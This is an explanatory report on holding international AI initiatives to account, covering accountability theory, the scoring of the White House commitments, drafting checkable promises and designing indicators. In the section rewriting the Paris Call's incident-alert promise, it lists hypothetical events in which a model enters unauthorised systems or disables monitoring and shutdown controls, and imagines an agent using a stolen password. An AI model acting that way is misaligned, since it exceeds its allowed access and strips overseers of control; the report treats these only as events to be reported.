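# Holding international AI initiatives to account: progress reviews and measurable outcomes

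## What accountability means for international AI initiatives

International AI initiatives are agreements in which governments, companies or both promise to build, test, use or regulate artificial intelligence in certain ways. Most are declarations and codes that signatories can ignore without legal consequences, but one is a treaty. Each contains commitments, which are individual promises that an outsider can assess separately. The governments and companies that join are called signatories, even if the text does not legally bind them. Seven of the main initiatives appeared between 2021 and November 2026. For four of these, nobody is responsible for checking whether the signatories kept their promises.

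Political scientists use "accountability" to mean an arrangement in which an actor must answer to others for what it did, is judged by a known standard, and may face consequences.

### The four parts

An accountability arrangement needs a standard (what the actor had to do), information (what it did), a judgement (whether that was good enough) and a consequence (what happens to the actor as a result). Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, define accountability using the same elements and add that both sides must accept the standard as legitimate and accept the judge's right to judge. A state that uses force alone "to hold another accountable" does not meet this condition. By the same reasoning, a government that bans chip exports to slow a rival's AI programme may constrain the rival, but does not hold it accountable.

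*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a "forum", such as a parliament, court, audit office or journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions. Scholars disagree about whether the definition should include the possibility of a penalty, since some think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens includes it, because without it the actor is merely passing on information, but he prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because many ombudsmen obtain redress without being able to punish anyone. The consequences can also come from someone other than the forum, as when an audit office exposes waste and parliament puts pressure on the minister.

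The looser word, "consequence", suits AI initiatives because almost no one can fine a signatory. But if any bad headline counts as a consequence, nearly every public promise comes with accountability. A sensible reading would include only consequences that the signatory could foresee when it signed and would rather avoid.

Both works distinguish accountability from transparency, although the two are often equated. Publishing a document gives a forum something to examine but does not create the forum. Consultation is also used as a substitute for accountability. Before the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, the organisers held six months of consultations and received over 1,500 written submissions, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Those consultations gathered views before a discussion, whereas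 accountability comes afterwards, although the expectation of it can change what people do in advance.

Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a quality one praises in an official, from accountability as a mechanism. The Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety from November 2026, uses the word in the first sense when its signatories "affirm the principle of responsibility and accountability for all actors". Its text includes no examiner for the Call and no review date. The French group CeSIA complained that the Call lacks teeth, as *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported. Teeth are the fourth part of accountability, and the Call also lacks the third.

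### Who owes an account to whom

Grant and Keohane distinguish two models of accountability. In the delegation model, the powerful answer to whoever gave them their power, while in the participation model they answer to the people their actions affect. These can be very different groups. The World Bank, for example, would answer to the US Treasury under the first model and to poor people in borrowing countries under the second.

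Governments in AI initiatives are accountable to each other because they exchanged promises. The basis for companies' accountability to governments is less obvious. A state can legislate for the companies it charters, but a developer that signs a code at a foreign summit received no power from most of the governments there. Grant and Keohane point out that firms and states generally acquired their power without anyone delegating it. In a voluntary initiative, the signature has to take the place of delegation. By signing, the company accepts a standard and, if the text provides for one, a judge of whether it has met that standard.

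The people affected by an AI initiative have the strongest moral claim to hold it to account, but the least power to do so. Oweke, in *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*, gives the example of cancer-detection algorithms trained on data from rich countries, which misdiagnose patients across the Global South. Those patients signed no agreement with the developer and did not elect its government. Giving a say to everyone affected is hard to apply as a principle because it is so broad. Grant and Keohane observe that it could let anyone who buys petrol sit in on OPEC's meetings. Democracy at home doesn't solve the problem either, since a government that responds well to its own voters may do so at the expense of foreigners. Grant and Keohane suggest more modest measures, such as a right to comment on draft rules and enough openness for the press to do its work.

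Somebody therefore has to speak for the people affected, usually a campaign group, a newspaper or their own government, and these want different things. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations for the UN dialogue, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A review of the same initiative could therefore be favourable or damning depending on which of them the initiative had to answer to.

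### Seven mechanisms

Grant and Keohane identify seven mechanisms through which the powerful do, in practice, answer for their conduct in world politics. Four rely mainly on delegated authority:

- **Hierarchical:** a superior can demote or dismiss a subordinate, as the UN Secretary-General can with UN officials.
- **Supervisory:** one organisation oversees another, as states oversee the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund through their executive boards.
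- **Fiscal:** funders demand reports and can withhold money, as with UN dues.
- **Legal:** a court or quasi-judicial body asks whether the actor obeyed formal rules.

The remaining three can operate without such authority:

- **Market:** investors and consumers stop buying, or charge more for capital.
- **Peer:** organisations rate their counterparts, and those with poor ratings struggle to find partners.
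- **Public reputational:** the actor loses prestige, even where no other mechanism is available.

No authority can compel compliance with a voluntary AI initiative, so it has these last three forms of accountability and only parts of the others. Its secretariat, if it has one, answers to the governments that fund it. A government can turn a company's summit promise into law, which national courts and regulators can enforce, but the company then answers to that law rather than to the initiative. Supervision and funding conditions work mainly on weak, dependent states. The major exception is the World Trade Organization (WTO), where powerful states accepted legal and supervisory accountability.

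A treaty does not automatically bring stronger accountability. Karlsson-Vinkhuyzen and Dahl (2025), in *Options for Strengthening Accountability Mechanisms in Global Environmental Governance*, find that states seldom create mechanisms with negative consequences for those that contribute too little. The Paris Agreement on climate change, for example, requires its compliance committee to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive".

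The three available mechanisms put more pressure on some targets than on others. Grant and Keohane rate the constraints on firms as stronger for consumer brands than for anonymous companies. Campaigners hurt Nike over sweatshop labour in the 1990s, although it had not necessarily broken any law. A company that sells a chatbot to the public is similarly exposed, more so than one that supplies models for use under other firms' names. Critics risk their own reputations too, and an outside group that scores AI companies does so with every score. In 1995 Greenpeace greatly overestimated the oil aboard Shell's Brent Spar installation and had to admit its mistake. An independent marine certification body broadly confirmed Shell's lower figure.

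Powerful states are hard to hold to account because only peer and reputational accountability apply to them consistently, and even these can fail. In Grant and Keohane's example, France, Germany and Russia denied legitimacy to the American attack on Iraq in 2003, but it went ahead. This is a problem for AI because the mechanisms are weakest against the two states with most of the computing capacity. The UN's scientific panel on AI, as Tanner and colleagues summarise it, attributes roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers to the United States and 15% to China. Neither state has signed the Paris Call, but both endorsed the nonbinding New Delhi Declaration, as Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) records.

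The typology rests on cases and argument and does not measure how often each mechanism changes conduct. It also leaves out ordinary bargaining, which Grant and Keohane treat separately as a "negotiation constraint". A government that needs other countries' chips, energy or customers may behave well for that reason alone.

### From inputs to impact

Whoever judges an initiative has to decide what to assess, and evaluators commonly arrange the options in a chain. Inputs are the money, people and access a signatory contributes. Outputs are what the signatory directly produces, such as a law, a report or a test. Outcomes are the changes in behaviour or conditions that the outputs were meant to bring about, and impact is the final effect on people.

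The signatories of the Paris Call agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format and to create a public repository, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). For example, a signatory government's testing institute might examine how much a new model could help someone attack a hospital's computers. The inputs would be the testers' salaries, the computing time and the developer's permission to test before release. The output would be a report in the shared format, open to anyone who visits the repository. An outcome would be the developer strengthening the model's safeguards, or a regulator in a country too poor to run the test using the report to demand a fix. The impact would be fewer hospitals offline and fewer patients harmed.

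Any step can fail even if the earlier ones succeed. The institute may have money but no access. It may publish a report but withhold the worst result as sensitive, which the wording allows. The developer may read the report and release the model unchanged. Or the developer may do everything right, but the attackers switch to a competitor's model, so the outcome is achieved without any impact.

Signatories control their inputs and outputs almost completely, their outcomes partly, and the impact hardly at all. Evidence also takes longer to appear at each step. Anyone can count reports after a month, but a fall in successful attacks might take years to show up and would have several possible causes. Reviewers therefore have good reasons to count outputs, and signatories have good reasons to encourage them. It is fairer to blame a government for a missing report than for an attack on a hospital.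 But reviewers can't tell whether patients are safer by counting the reports in a repository.

### Compliance and effectiveness

Compliance means doing what a commitment requires, while effectiveness means achieving the purpose for which the signatories made it. Experience with environmental treaties suggests that compliance should not be used as a measure of effectiveness.

Karlsson-Vinkhuyzen and Dahl write that countries with enough administrative capacity mostly submit the plans and reports that these treaties require, but that the treaties may still have little influence on what states do. Sometimes the treaty's design is at fault. The Convention on Biological Diversity contains nothing on deforestation, so even perfect compliance would leave a main cause of biodiversity loss unaddressed. The world fully met none of the twenty biodiversity targets for 2020, though losses might have been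 worse without the convention. An AI repository could fail in the same way if every signatory filed every report on time but the reports covered only flaws that developers had fixed long ago.

In the less familiar reverse case, a signatory breaks its promise but the intended outcome still happens. Suppose the signatories had promised to publish each finding within thirty days, a deadline that the Paris Call does not contain. One developer misses the deadline every time and skips some reports altogether. Yet its engineers know that findings will come out eventually, so they start to remove dangerous behaviour before release, which makes the public safer in the way the promise intended.

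Ambitious commitments make it more likely that a signatory will improve but still fail to comply. A signatory that promises to halve its serious incidents and cuts them by a third has broken its commitment, while one that promised only to "consider" the matter can comply by holding a meeting, even if its incidents don't fall. A spotless compliance record may therefore mean that the commitments were too easy. Reviewers need to report compliance and improvement separately, and then show whether the initiative caused the improvement.

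### Reviews, verification and courts

*AI Global Governance* (Canales, McDonald and Barber, 2024) sorts seventeen existing or proposed international mechanisms by their main function. Its "accountability" group includes the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's Universal Periodic Review of human rights and the WTO's dispute resolution. The grouping is reasonable, but these institutions do very different jobs.

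IAEA inspectors carry out technical verification, measuring and inspecting to check whether a state's declarations about its nuclear material are true. In the Universal Periodic Review, governments examine another government's human rights record and make recommendations, which it can decline. This is a progress review, a scheduled examination of what signatories have done since they made a commitment or since the last review. A WTO panel, much like a court, rules on whether a state broke a trade rule, and a state that ignores the ruling may face authorised retaliation.

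In AI, a verifier would check whether a developer really ran the test it reported, and on the same model it released. A reviewer would ask whether the developer kept its promise about testing and what it should do next. A court would decide whether the developer broke a rule and what it must pay or stop doing. Many reviews go ahead without verification, but their conclusions are then only as reliable as the signatories' own statements. The danger is that a minister or a customer will read a friendly review of self-reported answers as proof that a model is safe.

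The Paris Call shows how unsettled the meaning of accountability is. The text on the French presidency's site, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch government's copy both list "verification" among the areas that need urgent results. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits it from the same sentence. All three texts call for rigorous evaluation of AI models, but none provides for anyone to verify what signatories report about the Call.

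Reviews also differ in whom they examine. Karlsson-Vinkhuyzen and Dahl distinguish individual mechanisms, which look at each state's record, from collective ones such as the Paris Agreement's global stocktake, which assesses what all parties have achieved together. A collective review can find that overall progress is inadequate without identifying which states fell short.

### The main initiatives in December 2026

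Lists of signatories also need care because they vary by source and date. The Canadian page lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups behind the Paris Call, and describes the list as open to new endorsements. The Dutch page, from a day later, lists nine governments and nine companies, and omits the Japanese developer Sakana AI. For New Delhi, the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 89 endorsers, while IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives the later total of 91. The review date for the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation, comes from Tanner and colleagues. None of the three initiatives that rely on company promises has an examiner.

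| Initiative | Who promised | Who reports | Who examines | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul, 2024) | AI companies | Each company, in its own safety framework | No one | None set |
| Hiroshima code of conduct (G7, 2023) | Organisations developing advanced AI | Participating organisations, through the OECD-run HAIP reporting framework | No one | None set |
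| New Delhi Declaration (2026) | 91 countries and international organisations | No one | No one | None set |
| Paris Call (2026) | Nine governments, nine companies | No one | No one | None set |
| Global Digital Compact (2024) | UN member states | UN Secretary-General | UN member states | May 2027 |
| Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) | States and others that become parties | Each party | Conference of the Parties | First report within two years of joining |
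| UNESCO Recommendation on AI ethics (2021) | UNESCO member states | Member states | UNESCO's governing bodies | Four-year cycle |

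## Writing commitments that can be checked

A commitment is checkable if two competent reviewers, working separately from the same evidence, would reach the same verdict on whether a signatory kept it. Few AI commitments pass this test. Appointing an examiner would therefore not be enough to hold the signatories of most AI initiatives to account, because the examiner would struggle to work out what they had promised.

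### The parts of a checkable commitment

If companies promise "external red-teaming" (letting outsiders attack a model to find out what harm it could do), one reviewer might accept an afternoon's work by a friendly consultant, while another might expect weeks of work by specialists in biological weapons. A checkable version could read: "From 1 March 2027, each signatory company will have an outside team spend at least 200 hours attacking every new flagship model before release. Within 30 days of release, the company will publish the team's signed record of its hours, and the hours outsiders spent attacking the company's last flagship model released before 1 March 2027."

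The actor here is each signatory company, and the action is having outsiders attack the model. The scope is every new flagship model, the threshold is 200 hours, and the deadlines are the release and the thirtieth day after it. The baseline is the hours spent on the previous model, which shows whether the company is doing more than before. The signed record counts as the evidence. Some commitments don't need a baseline, such as a promise to publish a document that does not yet exist. A commitment without a deadline is much harder to check, because a signatory can always reply that it hasn't finished.

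The scope of a commitment is easy to get wrong. In July 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments from seven AI companies. The commitments mostly covered models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, such as GPT-4, so a company that never overtook GPT-4 would have had no models in scope. When eight more companies signed that September, the White House changed the comparison to the signing company's own most advanced model. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) record both versions in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* and show how hard it is to score promises that lack most of the parts above.

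### Scoring the White House commitments

Sixteen companies signed the three-page document, with Apple joining last in July 2024. It contained eight commitments but no criteria for deciding whether a company had done enough. Wang and colleagues therefore split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original wording, and judged every company on every indicator, making 480 judgements in all.

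They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, excluding leaks, press reports and outside analyses. An AI search tool supplemented their manual search. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship. Two of them independently scored all 480 pairs, giving a source and a quotation for each, and the whole team then settled disagreements.

Because of how the commitments were worded, the assessors had to invent standards. The companies had promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams, for instance. To earn the point, a company had to identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection passed. More companies might have passed if they had only needed to show that a team existed, a test that the commitment's wording also allows.

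The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements, or 75.6%. Calling this "substantial agreement", as Wang and colleagues do, is generous, because about half of the final answers were "yes" and two people answering "yes" at random half the time would have agreed on about half the judgements. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording and to uncertainty about how a commitment applied to a given company. They also found that some companies' documents were much more detailed than others'.

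The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple came last with 13%. The averages for the eight commitments varied even more:

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
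| Sharing information on risks | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

The score for marking content is high partly because the scorers gave credit to the half of the companies that made no audio or image models. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%, which is still the best result in the table.

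The last row has two figures because the paper is inconsistent. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it. The paper's abstract and introduction give 17% for the security of these weights, while the results section gives 22.9%. The whole gap comes from Palantir. The introduction lists it among eleven companies that scored zero, but in the detailed scores it gets credit for all three indicators. Those three answers move the average by about six points. The overall mean rounds to 53% either way.

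The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months before scoring ended, so the extra two months probably explain little of the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, a high score may reflect what a company was doing before it signed. The commitments had no baseline against which to check this. Apple's last place also calls for some caution, because the company had only about five months before scoring ended.

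### What a zero means

A company scored 1 on an indicator if the researchers found public documents showing that it had met the indicator, and 0 if they found none. A company that scored 0 may still have acted.

Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven in full and still scored zero on them. This is clearest for security, where a detailed account of how a company guards its model weights would help a thief, so silence may be good practice. The low score for weight security is therefore weak evidence that companies left their weights unguarded, but good evidence that the public cannot tell whether they did. Wang and colleagues reply that every security indicator was met by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more without much risk. They also argue that relying on companies'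 own publications is fair because each company then controls its score.

A company can also score 1 while acting against a commitment's aim. Meta earned the point on protecting children for partnering with two child-protection organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Any constructive step earned credit because the commitment included no way to weigh it against conduct with the opposite effect.

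An official review could do better by using three verdicts: kept, not kept and no evidence. It could then ask the company about each promise for which there was no evidence. Reading the 53% as "companies kept about half of their promises" wrongly counts promises with no evidence as broken.

Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments state a specific goal and what evidence would show that a company had met it. Commitments should also target particular companies or a particular layer of the supply chain, because it makes little sense to ask a company that trains no models to guard model weights. Finally, they should allow public verification, for example by requiring each company to report publicly, six months after signing, what it did about each commitment. The White House partly followed this advice in its 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse, which gave Meta and Microsoft different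 duties to suit their platforms.

The scoring exercise is good evidence of the problems these recommendations address, because the authors ran into each one themselves. It can't show that precise wording makes companies behave better, because the authors had no precisely worded commitments for comparison.

### The New Delhi texts

The New Delhi Declaration of February 2026 contains almost nothing a reviewer can check. In the copy published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, the endorsers "take note of" and "recognize" things six times each, and the word "voluntary" appears ten times. They take note, for example, of a charter on widening access to AI resources. A government does this simply by endorsing the declaration, so there is no later action to check. The closest the endorsers come to promising future conduct is that they "will work to foster shared understanding" of how AI could serve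 humanity.

Officials circulated the draft in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) eight days before the summit opened. It already has the same verbs throughout, so the wording was not a last-minute compromise at the summit. That draft was itself a revision, so earlier drafts may have been firmer.

*Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) criticises the declaration for lacking any mechanism to track voluntary commitments. The paper adds that the summits have no central secretariat and that nobody tracks deliverables from one summit to the next. The declaration itself contained little to track, so a tracking mechanism would have been more useful for the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, two voluntary promises that AI companies made at the same summit.

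One of these commitments concerns how people use AI. Fortune reported that the companies agreed to analyse and publish anonymised, aggregated insights into the use of their systems. Other accounts describe a looser commitment. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* says participants will work together to "generate evidence that supports policymaking" on matters such as jobs and skills, and IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* uses almost the same words. A reviewer can check whether a company published something, but not whether it worked towards generating evidence. Even under the version Fortune reported, a company might comply by publishing a single chart. A checkable version would need a publication schedule, a list of products and a minimum breakdown, such as use by country and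 occupation.

The other promise is to evaluate models in more languages and cultural contexts. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, welcome it as a clear requirement but worry that it could become a box-checking exercise. The actor and the action are clear, but the promise sets no threshold, so a company could comply by translating one English test into one more language. Many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark, and translated tests miss what local users need. For example, a health test written for Western patients may barely mention tuberculosis, which is common in India.

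Bhatia and colleagues want companies to publish detailed results periodically and to tell the communities they consulted what has improved. They also want evaluators to be independent of the companies, since developers can currently choose who gets access. A drafter could turn much of this into a commitment by listing the languages, requiring native speakers to write the questions and setting dates for publishing the results. Someone would still have to judge whether the questions are good, because counting languages does not measure their quality.

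### The Paris Call

The signatories of the Paris Call made firmer promises than the New Delhi endorsers, but some clauses are better drafted than others. The table below uses the text from Government.nl.

| Promise | Who made it | Can a reviewer check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and create a public repository | All signatories | Partly. The repository will exist or not, but signatories decide what is sensitive |
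| Comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise | All signatories | Only where a country has such standards |
| Disclose models' capabilities, limitations and known risks | Developers | Mostly. A reviewer can look for the document, but the clause has no list of models or required contents |
| Support evaluation by qualified outsiders "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Developers | No. Nobody has defined when it is appropriate |
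| Have mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training | Developers | Yes, but only with inside access or a demonstration |
| Offer whistleblowers secure and confidential channels | Governments | Yes for whether a channel exists, less so for whether it is safe to use |
| Share timely information on serious incidents | All signatories | No. They only "recognize the value of" strengthening the arrangements for doing so |

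None of these clauses has a deadline. The one on outside evaluation also commits developers to supporting it only in ways "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a developer could change nothing and still comply. Stanciuc reported that the companies had promised "shutdown switches and outside testing" but had accepted no shared risk limits. This summary is fair for a news story, but it makes the promise on testing sound firmer than it is.

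The announcement and the text differ most on incidents. President Macron wrote that he had obtained commitments from everyone on three priorities, including better sharing of alerts about serious incidents. The relevant part of the Call begins with signatories "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", but what they agree to do is recognise the value of sharing timely information and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Two reviewers could not agree on whether a company had broken this promise, because it is hard to say what would count as breaking it.

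### Rewriting the incident-alert promise

State laws in the US offer better models. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, while California's SB 53 allows 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Each deadline suits a different purpose. Three days is enough to warn others but rarely enough to find the cause, and after two weeks a company should know more but the warning may come too late. An international commitment could use both:

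> From 1 July 2027, each signatory company will send a written alert to a named contact in every signatory government within 72 hours of anyone working for it first recording any of these events, for any model it has trained, released or not: (a) an outsider has obtained the model's weights without permission; (b) the model has entered a computer system that its operators had not authorised it to use; (c) the model has disabled or evaded a monitoring or shutdown control, except in a test designed to provoke this; (d) a public authority has told the company in writing that someone used the model in an attack that killed a person or closed a hospital. Within 15 days of that first record, the company will send the same contacts a report on the cause and its response. It will keep a dated log of all suspected events, including those it decided not to report, and show it to the reviewer on request.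 By 1 July 2027, it will tell the reviewer how many such events it recorded in the previous twelve months and how many of them it reported to a government.

Suppose an engineer logs at 9:00 on a Monday that an AI agent has used a stolen password to enter a supplier's server. The company investigates, confirms the event at 17:00 on Thursday and alerts the governments at 9:00 on Friday. Under the wording of the Paris Call, two reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether four days is "timely". The rewritten commitment sets the deadline at 9:00 on Thursday, so both would find that the alert came a day late.

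The starting point of the deadline matters as much as its length. If the 72 hours began when the company confirmed the event, the same alert would have been more than two days early, and a company could gain time by investigating slowly. The rewritten clause counts from the first record because reviewers can look up its date. Event (d) similarly relies on a letter from a public authority so that reviewers do not have to decide for themselves whether the model contributed to a death, which experts might dispute for years.

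Managers could still discourage staff from recording suspicions, and the reviewer would learn of this only from whistleblowers, because the log would not show it. Event (c) might produce many trivial alerts, because agents may often get around minor controls. The signatories could raise the threshold for that event after a year of looking at the logs. A fixed list will also miss kinds of incident that nobody has thought of yet, so the signatories would need to revise it regularly.

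The promise would also suit some signatories better than others. Hugging Face signed the Call, but the clause doesn't cover hosting models that others have trained, which is much of the company's business. Hosts would need their own commitment, as Wang and colleagues' advice on targeting implies. A developer that lets anyone download its model weights also won't see most of what happens to them afterwards.

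### The case for vague wording

Drafters often choose vague wording deliberately, for some good reasons. The most obvious is that it attracts more members. The endorsers of the New Delhi Declaration include the United States and China, Russia and Ukraine, and Israel and Iran, which would be unlikely to all accept a duty to alert each other within 72 hours. The Paris Call is firmer, but it has only nine governments, and the United States and China are not among them. Google and Meta also stayed out.

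This fits the argument, but two texts are not much evidence. They also differ in subject, host and occasion, and the Call was only a few weeks old in early December 2026. The absentees stayed out despite its vague clause on incidents. Precision also does not always drive members away. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that companies from several countries, including Zhipu.ai from China, made a specific, dated promise to publish a safety framework "by the upcoming AI Summit in France". The ozone regime has dated targets, and almost every country belongs to it. But publishing a document is easy, so the Seoul promise is little evidence of whether rivals would accept a more demanding duty.

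Vague wording may still be useful if it keeps rivals talking until they are ready to promise more. The AI summits have not made this easy because, as Hickok and colleagues point out, the summits lack a framework for tracking progress from one to the next.

Another argument against specific commitments is that nobody knows yet what good practice looks like. If the White House had set a number of red-teaming hours in 2023, it might well have picked the wrong one. Wang and colleagues accept that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches. This is a good reason to let companies choose their methods, but commitments should still specify what evidence is due and when. People can learn from an experiment only if someone records the results, and the White House signatories left little public record. The Seoul commitments handle this better because they let each company choose its approach,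 "given the evolving state of the science", but require it to publish the result. Outsiders can then at least count the frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one, out of twenty that had agreed to by then.

Vague wording lets rivals who want different things agree, but only until a reviewer has to choose a meaning. "Protecting children", in the White House commitments, could mean stopping a model from generating abuse images or monitoring how young children use a chatbot. To score companies, Wang and colleagues had to decide what would count, and a company with a poor score could fairly object that it had never agreed to their standard. The review would then not meet Grant and Keohane's condition for accountability, that both sides accept the standard as legitimate.

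A declaration can be more precise in some parts than in others. Wang and colleagues suggest moving the details into appendices so that the main text stays readable. Drafters could also make the appendix optional, so that every government signs the principles and those that are willing also sign an appendix with dates, thresholds and required evidence. The list of endorsers would stay long, and anyone could see which governments had made commitments that a reviewer could check.

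## Choosing and combining indicators

An indicator is a defined observation or number that reviewers use to judge progress on a commitment. A well-drafted commitment defines part of its own indicator. The rewritten incident-alert promise, for example, gives companies 72 hours to warn governments, so a reviewer can count the late alerts. But that count doesn't show whether the alerts prevented any harm. Most commitments therefore need several indicators, and someone has to decide whether to combine them into one score.

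### Building an indicator

Designers should start with the result they want, because starting with the available data usually leads to counting documents. The aim of the incident-alert promise is that a failure at one company does not go on to harm people at another. The next step is to list what reviewers could observe at each link in the chain:

| Link | Possible indicator | Source of data | Main difficulty |
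|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Share of reportable events that the company alerted governments to within 72 hours | The company's log | The company writes the log |
| Outcome | Share of alerts after which other developers fixed the same weakness within 30 days | Tests of their models, or a survey | Testers need access |
| Impact | Harmful incidents with a cause that an earlier alert had described | Investigations | Few events and slow results |

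Designers then need to check whether the data exist and how hard they would be to collect. The promise already requires the log, so the output indicator might take a reviewer a few days per company. The outcome indicator needs testers with access to other developers' models. The impact indicator depends on someone finding the cause of each incident, and a fall from four incidents to two could easily be due to chance. A designer might begin with the output and outcome indicators, but should still list the impact indicator and mark it as having no data yet.

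The baseline has to measure the same thing as the indicator. Under the rewritten promise, companies must supply figures for the previous year. These figures give a baseline for the share of events reported at all, but not for the share reported within 72 hours. Reviewers would have to calculate both shares after the promise takes effect and use only the share reported at all to measure change.

A scoring rule turns the evidence into a value. Here the score could be the number of timely alerts divided by the number of reportable events, so a company with eight timely alerts for ten events scores 0.8. The rule also has to cover awkward cases, such as a company with no reportable events. That company should get no score, rather than a 0 or a 1, because it may have been safe or may not have looked for events.

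Finally, two people should score the same sample separately. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects their rate of agreement for matches that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that the scorers did no better than chance. The White House scorers initially agreed 75.6% of the time and would have agreed about 50% of the time by chance, so their kappa is about 0.51, which is "moderate" by a common rule of thumb. Where scorers disagree, the designer should rewrite the rule and test it on a new sample. If the scorers only settle each case by discussion, they will reach a final score, but the next pair will have the same problem.

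*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) shows how to write such rules. Five researchers put every document through the same eight-step series of tests to decide which laws and policies dealt with general-purpose AI. They recorded a "confirmed absence" only after a researcher had searched every type of source for that jurisdiction and found nothing. If the search was incomplete, they recorded "coverage uncertain". This takes more work than entering a zero, but it lets readers see whether a full search found no rule or the search was unfinished.

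### How states agreed on indicators for the Sustainable Development Goals

The best precedent for agreeing indicators among governments is the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), which all 193 UN member states adopted in 2015. The 17 goals cover areas such as poverty, health and climate, and are divided into 169 targets.

Diplomats wrote the targets for the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), and statisticians then had to find ways to measure them. The UN Statistical Commission set up the Inter-Agency and Expert Group on SDG Indicators (IAEG-SDGs) in March 2015. Its members are national statistical offices, while UN agencies and other international bodies are observers. It has 27 members, including Norway and Vanuatu, according to the United Nations' *Joint report of the Inter-agency and Expert Group* (2025).

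*Lessons from a Decade of Sustainable Development Goal Monitoring* (IAEG-SDGs, 2026) describes how the group developed its indicators. The group had nine months to produce a complete set. International agencies had already proposed 304, which statistical offices in 70 countries quickly assessed for feasibility. Three public consultations then brought in more than 12,000 comments. Some governments told their statisticians to oppose politically sensitive indicators, and some UN agencies lobbied national ministries for indicators whose methods the group doubted. The General Assembly endorsed the resulting set in July 2017, 28 months after the group's creation.

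Only about 30% of the targets contained a number that would show whether the world had met them, but the statisticians could not change them. They had advised the diplomats, mostly on a voluntary or ad hoc basis, to make targets quantifiable and time-bound, but the diplomats often did not follow the advice. The group now recommends giving statisticians a formal role while the targets are still under negotiation. AI summits could do the same with little effort by having someone try to score the draft declaration before ministers approve it.

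The group's most useful invention for AI was a way to sort indicators by the maturity of their methods and data. Tier I indicators have an established method, and countries regularly produce the data. This must be true of at least half of the countries, and cover half of the population, in every region where the indicator is relevant. Tier II indicators have a method but not regular data, and Tier III indicators had no established method yet. The figures for March 2026 come from IAEG-SDGs' *Tier Classification for Global SDG Indicators* (2026):

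| | Tier I | Tier II | Tier III | Mixed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At adoption | 83 | 59 | 83 | 5 | 230 |
| December 2019 | 116 | 92 | 20 | 4 | 232 |
| March 2026 | 165 | 61 | 0 | 8 | 234 |

Tier III disappeared mostly because of collaboration on new methods, as the group says, but also because the group replaced, revised or dropped some of the hardest indicators. The United Nations' *Report of the Inter-Agency and Expert Group on Sustainable Development Goal Indicators* (2019) records that 17 of the last 20 Tier III indicators had stalled or had no agency in charge of them. The group could find no replacement indicator for target 11.c, on helping the poorest countries to construct sustainable buildings from local materials, so the target was left without one. It later gained an indicator, which still had no data in October 2025, ten years after states had adopted the target.

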